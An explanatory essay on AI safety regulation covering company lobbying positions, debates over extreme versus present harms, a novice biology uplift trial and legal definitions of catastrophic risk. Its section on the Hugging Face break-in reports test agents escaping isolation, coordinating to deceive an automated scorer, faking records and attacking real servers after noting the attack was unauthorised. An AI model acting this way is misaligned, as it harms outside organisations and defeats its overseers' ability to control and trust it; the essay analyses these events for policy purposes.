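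OpenAI abandoned licences in 2025, when it had more serious rivals than in 2023, which suggests that blocking competitors was not its main reason for wanting them. Those rivals included the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had published a strong open-weight model that January. But an American licence would not have stopped DeepSeek from training models in China, and might have slowed OpenAI down more than DeepSeek. Altman may also have asked each group of senators for what it seemed ready to hear.

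By the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding federal rules. Anthropic had supported state laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, but in June it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough. It cited its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

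Anthropic's detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), covers only developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. They must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A start-up that trained a large model cheaply would be exempt until it grew, which answers much of the investors' 2023 objection. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models might become cheaper to train, and that a test of capabilities might then make more sense.

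The framework would require these developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. An independent evaluator would read the full version of each report, examine the company's best models and publish a review. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Fines would rise with repeated violations and the company's global revenue.

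Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases. It suggested that an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency could act on missing reports or an inadequate evaluation as well as on evidence of danger. To prevent abuse of these powers, legislators could require the agency to go to court before acting.

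Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts describes its terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk.

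Judging by this summary, the draft is narrower than the framework. It adopts the option of going to court, and a missing report or a poor evaluation would no longer be enough to block a model. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless Congress adopted something at least as strong as the company's framework, and legislators could reasonably doubt that this draft is strong enough.

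The investors of 2023 warned mostly about what regulation would cost newcomers, but this draft bill would do little harm to small companies. Anthropic and other large developers would take on new costs. Their largest gains would come from the bill's limits on what states and other federal agencies may do. They would have one set of national rules on these subjects, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

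OpenAI changed its position more often than Anthropic. On 3 June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which called for a federal framework based on recent state laws. It wanted CAISI (formerly the American AI Safety Institute) to be the main federal body for frontier safety. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026), the company wanted developers to improve their security and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing as well as after release. In July, OpenAI's models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

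On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), set out the company's new position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, with common tests, independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. His reasons were the recent jump in capabilities and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. One would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. The legislature had already passed all four when OpenAI endorsed them, and only the governor's decision remained.

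Lehane wrote that developers should slow down or stop when they could not meet shared safety standards. He did not ask for the licences that Altman had proposed in 2023. He wanted the rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and did not want them to become a policy against open-weight models. He also answered the charge that regulation would entrench the leading companies. He argued that those companies now largely write their own safety rules, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. This is a good argument about power over safety decisions, but it is less relevant to market share, which depends on who can afford to comply.

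Some people in the industry still make the older objection that such rules would protect established companies. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August proposals could create a "moat" around those companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones. OpenAI had said that its own new safeguards took a lot of engineering work and computing power and delayed its research. A law requiring the same safeguards would place similar burdens on its competitors. OpenAI had used this argument against state rules in 2025, when it told California's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

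SB 53's main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so Kimura's concern mostly applies if legislators later lower that threshold. He also accepted that more capable models might make the safeguards necessary, and that this could be true even if OpenAI gained a commercial advantage. Andreessen Horowitz went from writing letters to funding political campaigns. In August 2025, the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI.

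## Which harms should regulation put first?

A legislature that knows which companies a rule would help must still decide which dangers to deal with first. One statute can cover discrimination, fraud, market power and biological weapons, but parliamentary time is limited, and few people can test an AI model on a government's behalf.

### Extreme risks

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, 25 researchers circulated a paper arguing that governments should prepare for the largest risks well before they appear. *Science* published it the following year as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The researchers thought AI could outperform people across most important fields in this decade or the next, though they did not claim to know when. Spending on training the best models was tripling every year. Chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective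 annually and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient, so each year the same money bought about 3.5 times as much effective training as the year before.

Their next premise is that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a system by rewarding measurable results, but the measure rarely captures everything they want. The system may learn to satisfy the measure in a way nobody intended, or behave badly in situations its training didn't cover. If it is also good at hacking and manipulation, people may be unable to stop it, and the loss of control could be irreversible.

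Markets won't correct this by themselves. A firm that spends an extra year on safety pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people and a less careful rival may overtake it. The paper describes companies, governments and militaries under pressure to cut back human checks on AI decisions or "risk being outcompeted". It estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Governments also need years to build expertise, so if legislators start writing rules only after a dangerous ability appears, the rules will probably come too late.

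Because these forecasts could be wrong, the paper proposes requirements that take effect when models reach certain abilities and relax if progress slows. It also claims that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, but whether that is true depends on the kind of preparation. If the danger never comes, a duty to report test results will have been a small burden, while a ban on publishing model weights or a halt to development could have been a large one.

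Other critics object to discussing the subject at all. In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for attention to actual risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, relies on the standard risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to investigate an unlikely catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much to spend on preventing one. That requires a probability, and the available estimates are poor. The median respondent in a survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance that human-level AI would lead to something like human extinction at 5 per cent, but none of the respondents had a record of forecasting such events.

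### Present harms

Only a few civil society groups attended the summit at Bletchley Park. According to CSIS, most of those that came for the summit met at the British Library instead. Twelve organisations and researchers who attended later published a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. They argued that a decade of evidence already showed discrimination, privacy and security failures, and damage to competition. They said experts knew how to tackle many of these problems, so governments should first enforce existing laws and then fill the gaps with binding rules.

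They also argued that this was the best preparation for later dangers, because a society without the institutions to handle current problems would not be ready for later ones. One of the signatories, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, itself works on extreme risks. The argument is right about legal powers, since a regulator that can demand documents and impose fines can use those powers against any kind of harm. It is weaker on expertise, because years of checking hiring software for bias won't teach anyone to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen.

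Another reason to start with present harms is who suffers them. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Oliver Marsh pointed to automated decisions about welfare payments, credit and policing, which often affect people with little power to challenge them. Some of the harm occurs while companies are building AI. Workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic and sometimes traumatising material for ChatGPT.

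Two months before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had suggested a classification that would include such cases. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) sorted harms into accidents, misuse, supply-chain harms such as poor labour practices, and structural harms such as the concentration of economic power. They warned that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every AI system that then existed. Like the British white paper, they thought risk depends heavily on where people use a system.

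Many critics suspected that companies preferred to talk about the future because doing so, like Altman's proposed licences, placed few demands on the products they were already selling. Such talk also made those products sound powerful and the companies sound like the leading experts on their dangers. Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies spent lobbying the EU in one year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds in the field spent on advocacy. The gap in resources is real, but the €113 million covers all technology lobbying, most of it presumably unrelated to extinction. And many of those warning of extreme risks, including Bengio, were academics with no such product to sell, though some of his co-authors had ties to AI companies.

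Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, thought even a broader list of risks would be a mistake. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, she argued that regulation should begin with how to protect people rather than with what a technology might do badly. It had "set off red flags" for her that so many companies were willing to accept a risk-based approach. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the summit, also favoured a rights-based approach. She complained that talk of frontier models left out the workers who label data.

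Under a risk-based law, officials estimate how likely and how serious the harms from each kind of system are, and put the heaviest duties on the riskiest systems. A rights-based law gives people rights, such as equal treatment or a way to contest a decision, whichever system the decision came from. Someone treated unfairly by a program that officials considered low-risk may have no claim under a risk-based law, but she has one under a rights-based law.

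Rights work less well against rare disasters. A model that could help someone start a pandemic may violate nobody's rights while it sits on a server, and the people it might kill can't bring a case in advance. Somebody has to estimate the danger and act on it. So a legislature that cares about both kinds of harm will probably need rules based on such estimates as well as rules based on rights.

### Can the same rules serve both?

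People on both sides have said governments need not choose. Davies and Birtwistle wrote that "this need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release and holding developers to account would help with many different risks. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for action on discrimination and misinformation as well as future dangers, and said this was "not a question of either/or".

Several legal tools can address very different harms. A duty to report serious incidents can cover both a chatbot that encourages suicide and an AI agent that breaks into a company's computer systems. An employee who exposes false safety claims needs the same protection from dismissal whether the claims concern bias or bioweapons. The tests for these harms have much less in common. An auditor needs records of real applicants to find out whether a hiring program rejects too many older people, while a tester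 needs virologists and a secure place to work to find out whether a model could help make a virus. An agency that can afford only one of these teams has to choose which harm to test for, even if the law covers both.

Present harms may also contribute to catastrophic ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggested ways existing systems could worsen dangers that have other sources. For example, if recommendation software spreads false claims about a vaccine, a society may respond worse to a severe pandemic. This gives someone worried about catastrophe a reason to care about misinformation, but it wouldn't justify putting every present harm first, since some, such as racist credit scores, are wrong but don't endanger civilisation.

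### Concentrated power

Amba Kak, who leads the AI Now Institute, saw the danger in who controls the technology. As one of three civil society representatives at the summit, she praised the plans to test models before release but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. The argument is that a few firms own what everyone else needs to build AI, so they can set terms for customers, shut out rivals and influence the rules. If so, a government that allows this will find other harms harder to regulate later.

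Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market and are expanding into other parts of the AI business. They can give favoured developers better access to chips or sign exclusive deals. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzan Ali compared them to the railways that once carried 90 per cent of American coal. The states and Congress eventually regulated the railways' prices, and Ali proposed similar remedies for cloud companies, such as a duty to treat customers equally and, if necessary, splitting companies up.

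These remedies can conflict with measures against extreme risks. Officials can watch three frontier developers more easily than 30, and more competition might push developers to neglect safety. But a government that depends on three companies for its own computing may hesitate to punish them. A large market share doesn't prove harm by itself, since some firms are large because customers like what they sell, so Ali's examples of exclusive deals and preferential access matter more to his case than the two-thirds figure.

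### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, questioned the urgency felt by Bengio and his co-authors. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI will change society much as earlier general technologies such as electricity did. According to Tim O'Reilly, who interviewed Narayanan, their main premise is that the pace of adoption sets the pace of change, and adoption is slow because people, firms and infrastructure have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

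They therefore put resilience ahead of prevention. A government would make society harder to damage instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands. It could fund faster repairs to insecure software or better monitoring for new diseases. These defences work whether or not attackers use AI. According to a reading group's summary, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), some of the measures they favour are useful however AI develops, while others assume that people will keep control of it.

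The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) calls attempts to stop the spread of AI "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint. If one capable model leaks, the whole policy may fail, whereas no single leak disables hundreds of separate defences. The paper concedes that governments have invested little in this kind of resilience so far, partly because restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify than improvements to society at large.

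The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes their timetable. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of their claims, the first being that advanced AI will spread slowly. The group expects developments within two to ten years to bring a profound jump in capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the usual pace, but they describe their forecast as the median outcome, and people prepare for catastrophes because of outcomes far from the median. Hospitals may take 20 years to adopt a technology, but criminals can use it without institutional approval. Their best answer is probably that resilience helps in the bad cases too. It would help a good deal against a cyberattack or an epidemic, but much less against a system that could get around the defences.

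### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who signed the civil society statement, told Scientific American that the summit's narrow focus might distract policymakers from harms to people's rights. This worry predates ChatGPT. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one scholar said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

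The best test of the claim so far is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ mainly in content. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

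The catastrophic headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third. The smaller rise could easily be chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

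In the second study, however, the catastrophic headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The effect did not appear in the third and largest study, and Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded they had found no consistent evidence of distraction.

Their experiments are weak evidence about legislators. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on bioweapons can't spend the same month on welfare algorithms, whereas a member of the public can worry about both at once. Participants also read five headlines once, while legislators may hear the same message from advisers and lobbyists for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction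 effect on individuals, but regards the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

The AI summits offer a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe has held back rules on present harms. A count of AI laws or public budgets by type of harm would be a better one, but nobody seems to have published it. The Paris summit in February 2025 covered work, culture and public services much more fully than Britain's had, so if talk of catastrophe had been the obstacle, Paris should have been a good place to make progress. Yet participants quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* described a worrying push by political and industry leaders towards deregulation. Competition with China and a new American president contributed a lot to that push, so one summit proves little. It does suggest that those focused on catastrophe and those focused on present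 harms may have had more to fear from people who wanted few rules of any kind than from each other.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 covers both deepfakes and biological weapons. It notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This shows that the companies were uncertain, but not that a novice with a chatbot could succeed in a laboratory.

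Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus common in gene therapy, and did not give participants protocols or tell them which materials to choose.

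Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

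So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Given the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a working laboratory and all the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, though the researchers kept control of the design.

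The result is evidence against the claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 had already made virus-building easy for beginners. It also suggests that high scores on written biology tests overstate how much a model can help someone in a laboratory. It doesn't cover trained biologists, who may get more out of a model because they can recognise its mistakes, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. Even a modest improvement could matter if enough people tried, and no trial with volunteers can measure how many would.

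### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills produced evidence about loss of control. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated virtual computers without internet access. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution.

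The trouble had begun during training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but when the store broke down in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. On 8 July agents set up a new board.

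OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, which tests AI agents, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive it. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might help the rest.

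On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day about 700 agents took part in an attack on the company's servers. They ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one and took a limited amount of private data. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

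Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. By then agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the two events the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

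The outside researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Early reports had said they were looking for the answers to their test. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using. The public version had filters against hacking, which OpenAI had switched off for the test.

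OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase when giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one we get. But the columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argued that calling the agents a civilisation or a conspiracy distracts from human failures at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.

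These readings are compatible. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, a weak barrier and enough computing power to run for days, and any competent security team would want to fix all three. But no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them continued after noting that they probably shouldn't. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues had predicted this sort of behaviour, in which a system trained to score well pursues the score by means nobody wanted. The incident doesn't show that agents would seek power for its own sake, or that people could not have stopped them. Activity at Hugging Face was already falling by 13 July as many of the runs ended.

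The outside investigation leaves large gaps. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the limits of their inquiry and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse. They couldn't run the main model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although copies of that model had joined the attack. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked, apparently as small trials. OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack therefore still needs an independent check.

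Companies other than OpenAI have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

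In the argument over priorities, the incident mainly weakens the claim that loss of control is purely speculative. Loss of control has now happened on a small scale, to a company that had done nothing to invite it, so it also belongs among the present harms. The incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable, because slow adoption does not protect against a model that causes damage before its developer releases it.

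But Hugging Face's response to the intrusion gave their case for resilience some support. The company wanted AI to help it investigate, and the safety filters on leading American models interfered, as SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reported. It used Chinese models instead, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Requiring every model to refuse hacking requests might stop some attackers, but without an exception for people defending their own systems, it would have caused Hugging Face the same problem.

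## How do laws define the harm they are meant to prevent?

Legislators settle much of the argument over priorities when they define harm. A developer with a legal duty to assess "systemic risk" or "catastrophic risk" has to examine the harms the term covers and can leave out the rest. The EU's term covers damage to rights and to society, and sets no numerical threshold. The American terms require more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, caused in one of a few listed ways.

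### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other firms build on a model.

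"Society as a whole" could cover almost anything, so developers needed more guidance on what to test for. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, is more detailed. Signing is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act by other means.

Signatories to the Code must always assess four "specified" risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories must also list other risks their model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of these are systemic. The examples in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. A signatory must therefore consider fundamental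 rights, but if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk to them, it doesn't have to test for that risk in the detail that the Code requires for the four specified risks.

An earlier draft, from March 2025, put discrimination and privacy on an optional list. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the Act's preamble names both as examples of systemic risk. It blamed a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk counts only if advanced capabilities cause it. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen, argued that once a model is officially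 classed as posing systemic risk, nobody should filter its risks again by severity.

The Act gives some support to the drafters' narrow reading, because it requires a systemic risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, and employers were using biased screening programs long before these models existed. But leaving discrimination optional is hard to reconcile with the preamble. The final Code partly addresses the critics' objections, since developers must now at least consider rights, though they still decide first whether a risk to rights is systemic.

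### Catastrophic risk in the United States

The American definitions come from *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, the year before, and a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "much narrower". New York's governor then reportedly threatened to replace the text of her state's RAISE Act with California's or veto it, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026). The compromise, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

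The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, does the same. That month, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act*, which changes the list of ways the harm can arise.

| Law or bill | Size of harm | How it must arise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
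| EU AI Act: "systemic risk" | Significant impact, with no number | From the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | Risks not specific to those capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice: "systemic risk" | No number; developers set their own risk tiers | Four specified risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Other risks that the developer judges not to be systemic |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315: "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading the control of the developer or user | Publicly available information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute; lost share value |
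| FRONTIER Act: "catastrophic risk" | The same | The same, except that cyber weapons join the list and the help with weapons must not be publicly available | The same |

**The casualty threshold** is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so an attack that kills 10 people and badly injures 41 meets it. (*Section-by-Section Summary*, from Representative Trahan's office, gives the federal bill's figure as "50+", but the bill itself requires more than 50.) The alternative measure, property damage, includes damage to intangible property but not a fall in a company's share price. The American texts require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but none sets a probability. The risk can come from a model that the developer stores or uses internally and never releases.

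The harm must come from a "single incident", a term that none of the laws defines. If a model wrecks a power grid in one night, that is clearly a single incident. But if a model swindles 200,000 people out of $10,000 each over two years, for a total of $2 billion, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 200,000.

**Material contribution** means the model need not be the only cause. If a trained biologist does most of the work on a weapon and a model solves the step he was stuck on, the model has probably contributed materially. If it only corrected the spelling in his notes, it hasn't. Under these texts, courts decide where the line falls between such cases.

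The definition's list of routes to harm excludes more cases than its numerical thresholds do. If a model miscalculated drug doses and killed 60 hospital patients in a day, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition unless the model had also escaped its developer's or user's control. This is because a human who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault.

The state laws also count a cyberattack only if nobody meaningfully supervised the model, so they might not cover a $2 billion attack in which a criminal directed the model at every stage. The federal bill closes much of this gap by adding help with cyber weapons. Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 avoids this gap by covering offensive hacking generally. It also covers weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The EU Code makes developers assess harmful manipulation, which is not on any of the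 American lists.

**The exclusion of public information** protects a developer whose model repeats what anyone could find in a textbook. It is harder to apply when a model combines facts from 100 papers into a working plan. Every fact was public, but the plan probably wasn't available "in a substantially similar form", as the exclusion requires. The information must also be available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

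### What developers have to report

The laws use one definition, of catastrophic risk, to determine what a developer must plan for, and another to determine what it must report after something goes wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such reports, including preventing repeat incidents and finding new risks. Both are reasons to define reportable incidents more broadly than catastrophic risks, because small failures are more common than disasters and officials can learn from them without many people dying.

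California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, if it leads to death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

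One injured person is therefore enough to make stolen weights or loss of control reportable. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report either event even if nobody was hurt. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and would have 72 hours under the federal bill. All four shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines an incident slightly more broadly, to include weight theft that only damages property. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but doesn't change what the company must report.

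The EU defines a "serious incident" even more broadly. The term includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the Code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must also consider near misses when they reassess their risks.

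### Three cases

The American definitions don't cover a hiring system, built on a frontier model, that wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants. Even if each applicant lost $20,000 in wages, for a total of $2 billion, wages they never earned aren't normally their property, and rejecting applicants isn't one of the listed ways of causing harm. No American developer would have to report the rejections as a critical safety incident. The applicants could still sue under discrimination law, because SB 53 adds to the duties in other laws rather than replacing them.

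In the EU, the developer of the underlying model would have to consider discrimination, but could decide that it was not a systemic risk. The firm that sold the hiring system would also have duties once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. In draft guidance on incidents involving those systems, the European Commission (2025) listed misclassification as an example of a malfunction and accepted that malfunctions can cause serious harm indirectly. The firm would probably have to report the incident if the system had rejected people because of their sex or ethnic origin, but a system that rejected them because it couldn't read a common file format might have treated them badly without breaching any law on fundamental rights.

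Suppose AI agents break into a company without being told to and do $40 million of damage, but injure nobody. That is 4 per cent of the American threshold of $1 billion. The break-in could still show that the model poses a catastrophic risk, because it might use the same abilities to do over $1 billion of damage elsewhere. In that case, the developer would have to address the risk in its plans.

It is less certain that the developer would have to report the break-in. The state laws would require a report only if the agents had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, raises the same question. Under the federal bill, the developer would have to report the break-in as a loss of control. In the EU, hacking and loss of control are both specified risks, and the code of practice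 gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The last case is a model that gives someone material help with a pathogen, which then kills 60 people. All the laws cover this case, but the American ones set conditions. The state laws require "expert-level" help in making or releasing a weapon, so useful but elementary advice might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act instead requires help that isn't publicly available. And if the pathogen escaped from the laboratory of a researcher who meant no harm, it might not count as a weapon.

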